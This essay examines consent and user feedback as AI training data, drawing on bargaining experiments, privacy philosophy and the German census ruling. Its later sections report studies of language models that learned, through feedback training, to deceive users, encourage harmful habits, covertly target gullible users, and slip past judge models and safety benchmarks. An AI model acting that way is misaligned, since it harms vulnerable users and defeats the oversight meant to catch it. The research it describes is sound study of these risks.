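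To separate these possibilities, the researchers again used the ultimatum game and left some players unaware of any training. For the others, they varied whether players could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most players opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like players who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected unfair offers more often.

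The length of the notice does not seem to explain why so few people read it. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared a brief disclosure with a detailed one. Players changed their behaviour to a similar degree with either. They also spent about as long reading each, which suggests that they skimmed the detailed one.

The comparison between readers and non-readers is weakened because players decided for themselves whether to read. People who care a lot about fairness may be both more curious about what an AI will learn and quicker to reject a low offer, in which case the readers would have been stricter anyway. In the 2023 experiments, however, the researchers assigned the information at random, and the informed group still became stricter. Together, the results suggest that training matters to people who take the information in, and that opting in is poor evidence that someone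 has taken it in. The 2026 result also counts somewhat against the idea that players were strict because they felt watched, since the players who opted in without reading knew that an AI would learn from them and didn't become stricter.

Under the Due Diligence Principle, opting in to training is much better evidence of what a person means to allow than accepting general terms of service. But if a company knows that most people opt in without reading, it can't assume these people had any particular use of their reactions in mind.

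The number of people who agree also depends on which option they start with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Acquisti and colleagues (2013), who gave people in a shopping mall one of two gift cards and offered to swap it for the other. Of those who started with an anonymous $10 card, 52.1% kept it rather than take a $12 card that linked purchases to their name. Of those who started with the $12 card, only 9.7% swapped it for the anonymous one. The high rate of opting in to AI training may likewise be partly due to how the researchers presented the choice, and a different presentation might have produced a much lower rate.

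### How asking for consent changes the data

Asking for consent can also cause selection bias, which arises when the people who supply data differ systematically from the people the data are supposed to represent. Suppose a company wants to train an AI on the bargaining behaviour of 100 players. Of these, 60 tolerate unfair offers and 40 are strict, and the strict players are more reluctant to share their data.

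| Players | Number | Unfair offers rejected | Number who opt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 60 | 40% | 54 |
| Strict | 40 | 80% | 20 |
| All | 100 | 56% | 74 |

The full group rejects 56% of unfair offers, but the 74 who opt in reject only 51%. An AI trained on the choices of those 74 would overestimate how often people accept unfair offers. The strict players would then receive worse offers, partly because they had declined to take part.

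The experiment in *Opting In?* suggests that even among people who have agreed, those who have read about the training behave differently from those who haven't. The resulting data mix the choices of people who are knowingly teaching an AI with those of people who are just playing. Treiman and colleagues call on developers to document these shifts in behavior and account for them.

Neither problem is a strong reason for a company not to ask for consent if it can tolerate or correct the distortions already in its data. Feedback from chatbot users is highly selective. Meta's users rarely tapped the heart. Cooper and Zafiroglu found in their survey of ChatGPT users that daily users were more likely than others to have pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written comments.

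It's also unclear whether uninformed choices make better training data. Treiman and colleagues treat the change in behaviour as a departure from what people normally prefer. That makes sense if the goal is to predict how people bargain when no AI is learning from them. If the goal is an AI that acts as people think it should, answers from people who know they are teaching it may be more useful, though they may also teach it something terrible. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft had to shut the account down within 16 hours.

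### Changing one's behaviour without refusing

The players in the 2023 experiments gave up very little money. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one round, drawn at random from the 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was drawn and less than one cent on average. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, as Treiman and colleagues acknowledge, so players might care less about teaching an AI if it cost them a lot of money. This limitation matters less for feedback on chatbots, because users lose no money by tapping a heart or leaving it alone.

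It matters more that all of the experiments used the same game. Most people have a fairly clear idea of how $10 should be split, and so of what they would want an AI to learn. It's much harder to say what the woman with the cover letter would do if a notice beside the heart explained that her taps train the chatbot. She might tap it anyway, save it for replies that had helped her, or stop using it. Players also did not know how the AI would learn from their choices. Treiman and colleagues expect that people who did know would adapt, for example by becoming more punitive towards an AI that was learning to maximize its own earnings. If they are right, a user who knew that the chatbot was learning to win her approval might give it more carefully than one who knew only that her feedback would "improve the service".

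Most people also did not refuse to take part when they had the choice. The experiments therefore give little support to the claim that users would withhold their reactions if companies asked for them. They give more support to the narrower complaint that users would have reacted differently had they known how their reactions would be used. Suppose a guest tells a restaurant owner that dinner was lovely, and later finds that he has published the remark as a review. She may be willing to write reviews, but she would have mentioned that the fish was cold. The owner treated a polite remark as her full opinion of the meal. A chatbot user who sent a heart to say thanks could make the same complaint, even if she would happily have agreed to help train the chatbot.

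This complaint is about consent as well as accuracy, because what a reaction means depends partly on what the person thinks it is for. A defender of the company could reply that the guest agreed to speak and the user agreed to tap. But someone who would have reacted differently had she known about the training has not agreed to provide that reaction as a lesson, although she might have agreed to provide another. So training can be a material fact even for people who have no objection to it.

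### What chatbot users expect and prefer

Some users give feedback because they want to help train the system. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, 76% of respondents had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. The 152 who had written comments most often named "contribute to AI development" as their main motive, followed by commenting on their particular use of the system, reporting a technical problem and suggesting improvements. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. If someone writes a comment in order to contribute to AI development, it is hard to argue that the company needs to tell her it may learn from her comment.

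This may not hold for everyone who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked respondents about their motives only if they had written comments, and pressing a button takes so little effort that people may do it just to express thanks or annoyance. Their respondents were also unusually familiar with the technology. Some 41% had used AI, machine learning or data science tools before ChatGPT, and 21% had worked in a related field. Among 78 respondents who had not submitted feedback, the most common reason, given by about a third, was that they didn't know they could.

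Even the people who wrote comments mostly mentioned bugs, incorrect information and the speed and quality of responses when Cooper and Zafiroglu asked them what feedback was most useful. Giving such feedback is closer to reporting a fault than to agreeing that the system should be trained to win approval. Only 11% of them had received any follow-up, so few could have found out what the company did with their comments.

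*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users about the sharing of their conversations with other parties. The survey was based on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is appropriate if it respects the norms of the setting the information came from. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT had shared their conversations with a recipient such as a hospital, a university researcher or a big technology company. The scenarios differed in who received the conversations, for what purpose, whether identifying details were removed, and whether the user was informed or asked for consent. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100, and the average was 37.6.

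Ratings were about four points lower when users were not informed than when they were asked for consent in advance. But scenarios in which users were informed without being asked scored almost the same as those with consent, and the 0.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. There was also no detectable difference between "training future AI models" and other purposes, such as improving the user experience or personalizing advertising.

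These results are weak evidence against the view that users want a separate say over training. Participants minded not being told, but they did not mind training more than other uses, and they seemed to care about being informed rather than about being asked. However, even the four-point effect is small next to the ratings' standard deviation of 31 points. Seven details changed from one scenario to the next, so participants may have reacted mainly to someone else having their conversations and paid little attention to the purpose. The phrase "training future AI models" also leaves out what the models will learn to do, so the ratings can't show how people feel about a model that learns to raise their approval.

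Participants accepted some uses of their chats more readily than others. Although 82% considered conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive, participants' average willingness to let a chatbot use their chat history for more personalized responses was 63 out of 100. Their average willingness to let the same history be used to make their social media posts more popular was 27. People may have found the first use easier to accept because it benefits them in the same place they had the conversation. Training a model for everybody falls somewhere between the two, because the user gets an improved chatbot but so does everyone else, and the improvement may not be one she wanted.

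To their surprise, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg found in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* that people were more willing to join studies in which they would talk to a chatbot if their data would be used for model training or personalization. Each of the 157 participants judged 12 descriptions of such studies, drawn from 864 combinations of topic, storage period, access to the data and other conditions. Participants were also more willing to join if the study removed identifying details and asked for explicit consent, and less willing if it kept the data longer or gave more people access.

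The increase may reflect a belief that a study is more worthwhile if its data also improve a model. But people who join a study expect researchers to use what they say, while someone who opens a chatbot to check a cover letter wants help with the letter. Participants' willingness therefore doesn't show that chatbot users would be willing, but it does weaken the argument that a company must keep quiet about training because users would refuse if they knew.

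## The argument from informational autonomy

A company needs a user's consent to train on her reactions only if she has some claim over how it uses them. One reason to think she does is informational autonomy, which is a person's control over what others know about her and what they use it for. It is valued because she needs that control to govern her own conduct.

Informational autonomy differs from secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Privacy* gives the example of medical data, which are private but not secret, since many people in the health system know them. The woman who asked about her cover letter told the company about her heart, but she can still object to how it used that information. Better data security would not answer her objection either, because a company could encrypt every log, prevent any theft, and still train on them all.

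Ownership is also a poor fit. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, such as rights over one's property and one's person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Thomas Scanlon replied that people have a special interest in being free from certain intrusions, which conventional limits on observation protect. A record that a user liked a reply describes both her and the reply, which the company's model wrote, so neither she nor the company obviously owns it. Even if the company does, it may owe her something before using the record, just as a photographer can own a portrait and still need the sitter's permission to put it on a soap packet.

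### From covert observation to the census

Benn (1971), in *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons*, begins with two people who retire to the bushes, where they expect nobody to see them. If they are in fact in full view of passers-by, the passers-by have not misled them, but someone who hides nearby to watch has. Benn objects to covert observation because the watcher deceives people about their own situation. They are trying to choose what to do in light of their circumstances, and he secretly changes those circumstances. He therefore fails to respect them as people who make choices, even if they never find out and he never tells anyone.

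Germany's constitutional court gave a related idea legal force in 1983. A new census law required West Germans to answer questions about matters such as their religion, job, commute and heating. According to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge*, the court suspended the census in April, and the government could not hold a modified one until 1987. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* accepted nearly all of the questions, subject to better safeguards. But it struck down provisions that let officials use addresses and other answers collected for the census to correct the local registers of residents, or pass individual records, with names removed, to ministries and municipalities.

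The judges based this on a right to "informational self-determination", which lets each person decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of her personal data. They reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them cannot plan and decide freely. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home. The judges also held that how the data may be used matters most. Since computers can link one trivial fact to many others, they concluded that no personal data can any longer be assumed to be insignificant, which would include even something as trivial as a heart under a chatbot's reply.

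The Federal Constitutional Court denied that people have absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person also reflects the society she lives in. It allowed restrictions on that control if they serve an overriding public interest and have a clear basis in law. The case also concerned a state that could fine people for refusing to answer. The judges' reasoning about self-determination can still apply to companies, but chatbot users have a weaker complaint than those citizens because they are free not to use the product.

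In *The Value of Privacy*, the philosopher Beate Rössler (2007) extends this reasoning to dealings between private people. She argues that informational privacy requires that a person can make well-founded assumptions about what the people and institutions she deals with know about her. A woman who goes out shopping expects strangers to see her and notice what she is wearing, but she does not expect a hidden camera to record her so that others can replay and analyse her actions elsewhere. If she had known about the camera, she might have behaved differently. Rössler concludes that the woman acted "under false pretenses" and that her behaviour was not really self-determined, even if she never discovers the camera.

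Rössler's other example is closer to a chat with an AI system. An employer secretly obtains an employee's medical history from her doctor or insurer. She continues to choose what to tell him and what to leave out, without knowing that he has read the file. Even if he treats her no differently, he has taken away some of her control over how she appears to him.

### Judging a use by its setting

Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity, which Tran and colleagues used in their survey. The theory starts from the norms of a setting instead of the individual's choices. In an example from the *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on digital social research, many patients do not mind if their doctor shares their records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

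Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes these norms with five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle", or the conditions under which it passes. Comparing the parameters before and after a change can show what people find troubling about it. For example, a street camera changes the transmission principle even if it records only what any passer-by could see, because people on a street can normally see who is looking at them, and with a camera they cannot.

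The same comparison works for a heart.

| Parameter | Heart under a friend's message | Heart used to train a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| About whom | The person who taps it | The person who taps it |
| Sender | The same person | The same person |
| Recipient | The friend | The company |
| Type of information | "I liked that" | A label of 1 attached to a conversation |
| Conditions | Each can see how the other responds | The company keeps the record, and the user cannot see what it does with it |

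The last three rows differ, which helps explain why the training use would surprise some people. Whether it is wrong depends on which norms apply to chatbots, which are too new to have settled norms. Nissenbaum holds that a setting's purposes and values define it, as curing disease and relieving pain partly define health care. If people use chatbots to get good advice, training that improves the advice may fit the setting, but training that only earns more hearts may not. Stahl (2020), in *Privacy in Public*, objects that without an account of the good a setting is supposed to provide, the theory risks treating current practices as legitimate simply because they are established. He is writing about political speech, but the problem is at least as serious for chatbots, because the companies that run them largely set current practices.

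Contextual integrity also gives only limited support to separate consent. Nissenbaum criticizes the "notice and choice" approach, which counts any practice as respecting privacy if people receive a notice and can refuse. On her theory, a company might be entitled to train on some reactions without asking, while training on others might be wrong even if users agreed.

Implicit feedback raises a further difficulty, which Nissenbaum acknowledges. Raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning of their own, so norms about types of information do not apply to them. People have firm views about whether a friend may repeat what they said about their marriage, but none about a record that they replied to an AI character within ten minutes. Benn's and Rössler's accounts handle this difficulty better because their objection depends on a person's false assumptions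 about her situation, not on the signal having a meaning.

### The steps of the argument

Benn's and Rössler's ideas can be combined into an argument that a company wrongs a user if it invites her to chat or play and then trains on her reactions without telling her:

1. A person governs her part in an exchange only if the other party has not left her mistaken about who is recording her and for what.
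2. A company that uses her reactions as a training signal changes what her conduct does.
3. An invitation to chat or play does not tell her this.
4. Anyone who knowingly keeps a person from governing her part in an exchange wrongs her, even if nothing bad follows.

An example may clarify how training changes what her conduct does. Suppose a museum puts a green button and a red button by the exit of each gallery, under a sign asking visitors whether they enjoyed it. The museum has to close one gallery and will choose the one with the fewest green presses, but visitors assume the staff would just like to know what they thought. A visitor who presses red because the room was cold has voted to close the gallery, although she thought she was commenting on her visit. Similarly, when the woman with the cover letter thanked the chatbot, she also helped decide how it answers other people.

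The first step should be restricted to mistakes about things that bear on how the user would want to act. People are always mistaken about something, and a user who believes the computer is in Ohio when it is in Iowa still governs her part in the chat. In the bargaining experiments, people who knew they were training an AI rejected more low offers, which is some evidence that training does bear on how people would want to act.

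### Whether users already know

A company might reply that none of its users are mistaken, since everyone knows that online services learn from their users. The survey by Tran and colleagues partly supports this reply. ChatGPT users tended to disagree with the statement that their chats with such bots would stay private, giving it an average of 40 out of 100. People who expect so little privacy can't easily claim that the company led them to expect more.

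However, someone can suspect that a company uses her chats without knowing how. The German judges were concerned about people who cannot tell who knows what about them, and someone with only a vague suspicion is in that position. Rössler says that merely suspecting a leak could severely restrict how freely the employee acts. A chatbot user who thinks "they probably use everything somehow" doesn't know whether the company uses a heart, a pause or a repeated question, or what it uses them for. Even if she becomes generally wary, she can't decide which reactions she wants to give.

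The company's reply works for some people. A programmer who has read Cursor's account of how it trains Tab knows that accepting a suggestion provides training signal. The company has not misled her, so any complaint she has must be that she can't refuse.

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, doubts that better notices could put everyone in this programmer's position. She argues that asking people to consent based on a notice wrongly assumes that they can understand all the relevant facts when they choose. Her objection would defeat the argument from informational autonomy if users had to understand reward models to govern their part in a chat. But they don't have to, just as the museum visitor needs to know that she is voting but not how the museum adds up the votes.

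### Records that nobody reads and reactions that hardly count

Benn's hidden watcher is a person, and people may someday look at the film from Rössler's camera, but a company may turn a million conversations into labels without any employee reading one. This removes much of what people dislike about having an audience, since nobody laughs at the user or thinks less of her. But she is still mistaken about what her reaction does. The museum's visitors would have the same complaint if a machine counted the votes and no curator saw who pressed which button. The 1983 judgment also concerned automatic processing, in which computers can store and combine records that no official reads.

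The company could find better support in the Federal Constitutional Court's comments on statistics. The judges accepted that nobody can specify all the purposes of a census in advance. They had no constitutional objection to collecting data for strictly statistical purposes if the state keeps the answers confidential and anonymizes them as soon as possible. Training on pooled, anonymous reactions looks similar. Meta, for example, removed identifying details from the conversations in its Love Reactions study.

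Anonymity is a good answer to the worry about what others know but a weaker one to the worry about use, because an anonymous heart trains the chatbot just as well as one with a name attached. Another important difference between the two cases is that West Germans knew about the census, since a published law described it and they had to fill in the forms. The judges relaxed the rule about fixing purposes in advance, but they did not permit a secret census.

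One user's contribution is also tiny. Meta's reward model learned from about 100,000 hearts, and if any one of them had been missing, the chatbot would almost certainly have turned out the same. But the user's complaint is that she didn't know what she was taking part in, and the size of her contribution doesn't answer that. It would be a decisive reply if she were complaining that her heart had made the chatbot worse. Similarly, the museum should not conceal the vote from a visitor, even though her vote will rarely decide which gallery closes. The museum installed the buttons for the combined effect of all the presses, so it can't defend the policy by pointing out how little each press matters.

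Even so, a very small effect gives her less reason to want to know. The bargaining experiments don't show how much less, because players who were told that their answers would train an AI could reasonably have imagined that their own choices would shape it, while a ChatGPT user who understood how small her effect is would not. Some people, including many voters, care about what they contribute to even when they can't affect the outcome, but others may not.

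### Reactions given to the other party

The woman chose to send her heart reaction to the company's chatbot, so it may seem odd for her to claim control over it. American courts have applied a similar idea, the third-party doctrine, which holds that people lose any reasonable expectation of privacy in information they share with others. Stahl explains that critics attack the doctrine because almost everything people do with digital technology passes through some company. US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor questioned whether it wrongly treats secrecy as a precondition of privacy.

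On the view that privacy is a matter of control, a person can share information and keep some say over what happens to it. Stahl notes that the person can't be certain how others will use it, but social and legal norms can preserve part of her control. This is why a patient can tell her doctor about an illness without giving the doctor permission to sell the story. The objection would be correct if privacy consisted only in others' lack of access to information, because the company obviously has access.

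The chatbot case is harder than the doctor's because the information need not go to anyone new. The same company receives it and trains on it, so only the purpose changes. The census judgment helps here because the judges held that a new purpose can matter even when the state already has the information. It is also doubtful that users "give" implicit feedback to anyone, since they repeat a question to get an answer and close the window to do something else.

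Friends, too, learn what pleases us without asking permission. Part of the difference is that we can watch a friend learning and respond, for instance by telling her to stop agreeing with everything. But reciprocity can't be the whole explanation. A comedian might try out jokes on friends over dinner, remember which ones made them laugh, and use those on stage. The friends might feel slightly used when they found out, though many would only be amused. The audience at a club night advertised as "work in progress" has no such complaint, because people there know that their laughter helps to choose the material. The dinner example suggests that the wrong can be very small when the use is close to what people expect of one another. It doesn't show that the wrong disappears, since it would be odd for the comedian to deny testing the jokes if a friend asked.

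### A system that learns only to be clearer

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that a harmless use wrongs anybody if nobody discovers it. In *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, Doyle (2009) similarly argues that covert watching or listening is not wrong if nobody discovers or publicizes it, and that Benn fails to show otherwise. He thinks that when people do discover it, it can do grave harm and deserves severe punishment.

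To test this view on training, we need a case in which the training does only good. Suppose a software publisher offers an assistant that explains how to fill in a tax form. If a user asks the same question twice, the software records that the first explanation was unclear, and the publisher trains the assistant to give fewer explanations of that kind. The training changes only the wording, so the assistant learns to use shorter sentences and define its terms, but not to flatter people, prolong the chat or alter the advice. The training reduces the share of users who have to ask twice from 30% to 18%. The publisher strips out names, deletes the conversations after the training and never tells anyone about it.

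A second publisher does the same, except that a line above its chat box explains that repeated questions train the assistant to be clearer. Suppose its users behave the same way and it gets the same results. If the second publisher treats its users better than the first, the reason can't be that it harms them less.

It does seem to treat them better, though not by much. A user of the first assistant who learned about the training years later might reasonably say, "You could have told me." A defender of Doyle can answer that the discovery caused her distress, and that she had nothing to regret before it. Posner, in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, counts such distress as a real harm even if it has no rational basis, like nightmares after a horror film. But her complaint is about the years in which the publisher could have told her and didn't. Benn and Rössler can explain why this complaint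 is sensible, whereas on Doyle's view it is mistaken.

Intuitions about such cases are not strong evidence, and someone can consistently feel that the first publisher did nothing wrong. Still, most people would be annoyed to learn that their button presses at the museum had counted as votes, even if the right gallery closed. It would be strange if none of that complaint applied to a publisher.

The example also separates complaints about informational autonomy from complaints about harm. In a variant of it, each publisher could train its assistant to flatter people at the expense of good advice.

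| What the assistant learns | Users know about the training | Users do not know |
|---|---|---|
| To be clearer | No complaint | Informational autonomy |
| To flatter at the expense of good advice | Harm | Informational autonomy and harm |

### A right to know and a right to refuse

If the wrong is leaving users mistaken, a company can avoid it by telling them the truth. On this argument, users therefore have a fairly good claim to know that their reactions train the system. The tax publisher can meet this claim with one line of text, and its users keep the benefits of clearer explanations.

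A claim to refuse the training needs further support, because a user who knows about it and keeps chatting is no longer mistaken, even if her only alternative is to leave. Rössler argues that knowledge is not enough for people who don't want others to observe them or store information about them, because they then have to adapt their behaviour to the observation. A right to decide how others use one's information, like the one the German judges recognized, would also include some power to refuse.

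How much users need this power depends on the kind of feedback. A user who knows that hearts train the chatbot can stop tapping them, but that may not be enough, since Meta counted a reply without a heart as a zero. Implicit feedback is harder to withhold, because a user would have to avoid asking again when she is confused, or pretend to be interested when she is bored. If the company offers no setting to turn training off, she must hide her reactions, contribute against her will or stop using the service.

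The company could answer that one person's preference weighs little against better answers for millions. Mokrosinska (2017), in *Privacy and Autonomy*, describes how privacy loses to social goods such as security and free speech in courts and public debate, where people treat it as a private interest. She notes that many philosophers now understand autonomy as something people exercise within social relationships, so protecting privacy also protects those relationships. By this reasoning, quietly recording users' reactions to a chatbot affects how freely everyone can talk to it. The company's answer gives some reason to deny users a right to refuse, since a model may learn less if many people opt out, but little reason to deny them a right to know. The exception is if users would refuse or behave differently once they knew, and in that case the company benefits from their mistake.

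Informational autonomy also does little to explain the claims of people who cannot govern their part in an exchange. A patient in a coma has a claim that visitors not photograph her, although she cannot act. *Pluralism about the Value of Privacy* responds to counterexamples to the autonomy view by arguing that autonomy is one reason to respect privacy but not the only one. A small child who plays with an AI character may likewise have claims that do not depend on whether anyone could explain training to her.

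For adults who do understand, the argument applies equally to good and bad uses of their reactions. The same objection applies whether a company secretly trains a chatbot to explain things clearly or to flatter. Under this argument, a user has no objection if she knows that her hearts train a chatbot to win more hearts and freely lets this happen, even if the chatbot learns to tell her that every letter is ready to send.

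## Being optimized against

A user who knows that her heart reactions train a chatbot can't complain that the company misled her about their use, but she may still object to what the training produces. A company that only records her reactions learns something about her. If it also trains on them, it builds a system that is better at getting the same reactions from her and other people, and a reaction can have many causes.

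The woman with the cover letter might tap the heart because the chatbot found the misspelled name. She might also tap it because the chatbot flattered her, seemed hurt when she was about to leave, or falsely told her that employers love letters like hers. The reply gets the same label in each case, so training can select for flattery, pressure and deceit as well as for good advice.

A system optimizes against a person when she is the source of its target and it can raise that target by means that set back her aims or bypass her judgment. Flattery sets back the woman's aims if she loses the job because of it. A show of hurt feelings bypasses her judgment even if she gets the job, because it wins the heart without giving her any reason to think the reply was good.

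### When training works for the user

Training a system on a user's reactions helps her if the easiest way to raise the score is to do what she wants and would still want if she saw how the system did it; otherwise, the training works against her.

| Reaction | A way of earning it that serves her | A way that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a code suggestion | Writing the code she meant | Writing code that looks right and fails later |
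| A heart under advice | Pointing out a mistake | Praising her |
| Not repeating a question | Explaining clearly | Making her feel stupid for asking |
| Coming back the next day | Being useful | Making her feel guilty for staying away |

Every row has an entry in the last column, but these methods don't all work equally well. Training tends to discourage bad code because programmers can soon check it. But the woman can't tell how an employer will read her letter, and she taps the heart long before a rejection arrives. Being optimized against is therefore a matter of degree, and much training on people's reactions benefits them.

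### Manipulation that nobody intended

A company can end up with a manipulative system without wanting one or thinking of the tactics it uses. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. For example, training a video recommender to maximize engagement may give it an incentive to steer people into a long series, because many will keep watching to avoid wasting the hours they have already spent.

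An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since training may never produce it. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent separately from incentives. They define a system as intending an influence if we can understand it as planning how that influence will serve its objective. They don't claim that such a system has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible for making it safe, however unpredictable it becomes.

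Covertness matters most for consent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she does not. A company could thus make its chatbot less manipulative by telling users that the chatbot learns to win their approval. But a user could know this and still not notice when a particular compliment results from that learning. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much a person must be unaware of before an influence counts as covert.

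An earlier experiment had shown that a system can learn through training how to steer people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded how people played simple games and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then trained a second system, the "adversary", to steer that network towards a chosen result, and tested the adversary on new people.

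In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice had a reward behind it. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. It learned to reward the target square when the player was likely to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards when she was likely to miss them. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time. In a second game, which tested attention, the adversary could decide only when the rare "don't press" signals appeared, and players made an average of 11.7 errors instead of 9.5.

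The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to a partner. The amount given tripled, and the partner chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues had the adversary play the partner. When they trained it to earn as much as possible, it returned a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. When they trained it on the same records of human play to equalize the two players' earnings, it narrowed the gap. The same human reactions can thus help a system exploit people or treat them fairly, depending on what it is trained to do.

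These games were artificial and the stakes were small. When Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, announced the research, Dezfouli called it theoretical (CSIRO, 2021). People also differ in how easily a system can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied two games of the same kinds and classed 36% of players as resistant. Players' earlier behavior partly predicted their susceptibility.

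### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down data of the kind chatbot companies collect. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to be safe. Another AI model wrote thousands of opening situations, and a third played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

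After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had given a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two answers to the same prompt. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

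| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | She wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but she can't see this | Say the booking succeeded, or talk her out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | She is unsure about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Her question reveals her views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

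The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering taking medicines from work and selling them to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep colleagues from noticing. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

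So far, every simulated user had rewarded the harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy talk, where many real people would mark down a chatbot that encouraged their gambling. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-talk setting with a mixture of users, only some of whom were gameable, meaning that the model could win their approval by manipulation or deception. Each user had a short profile, and the gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

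The model could target gullible users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the users who liked red even faster. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others.

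On a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people. The other 980,000 would see a sensible chatbot and might doubt there was a problem. If the company read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen users, the sample would include two gameable users on average, but it would have a 13% chance of including none. General tests may not help either, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

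The figure of 20,000 shows how many people a small percentage can include, but it isn't an estimate of how many are gameable. Williams and colleagues chose the 2%, and everyone in that setting was asking about a problem such as drinking, overspending or theft. If only a tenth of the million users had such conversations, 2% of them would be 2,000 people.

### Why other judges only partly prevented it

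One remedy is to check conversations for harm before training on them. Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto the harmful ones. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that trained the model to avoid the vetoed replies instead of just discarding them. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

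The judge failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, it recognized most of the blatant cases but let borderline replies through, and training on these was enough to teach the model to produce replies that the judge would have vetoed. In booking help and advice on actions, the judge missed subtler steering. The researchers showed the judge the failed bookings and told it that hiding such errors from the user was deceptive. The model then stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to ask questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users may never realize that such a question changed their minds about a trip, though they would have discovered a false confirmation at the airport.

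Williams and colleagues also mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the models' scores on the general tests, which could make a company overconfident.

### What simulation leaves unproved

The simulated users may reward bad behavior more readily than real people would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Real users rate only some of their conversations, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are noisier than simulated ones, and companies usually combine these ratings with other rewards. The models were also far weaker than current commercial ones. A more capable model might be better at recognizing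 users it can manipulate, but it might also have had more thorough safety training.

Williams and colleagues respond that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users sometimes reward harmful replies. They did not test this on people, partly because exposing people to such replies could be unethical. Other researchers have since produced evidence about what real users reward.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or scripting personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. The most common severe risk, distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated,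 those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when there were signs that they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and immediately regretting it. The rate was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false. Training on these ratings can therefore reward harm that users don't recognize, even while it penalizes harm that they do.

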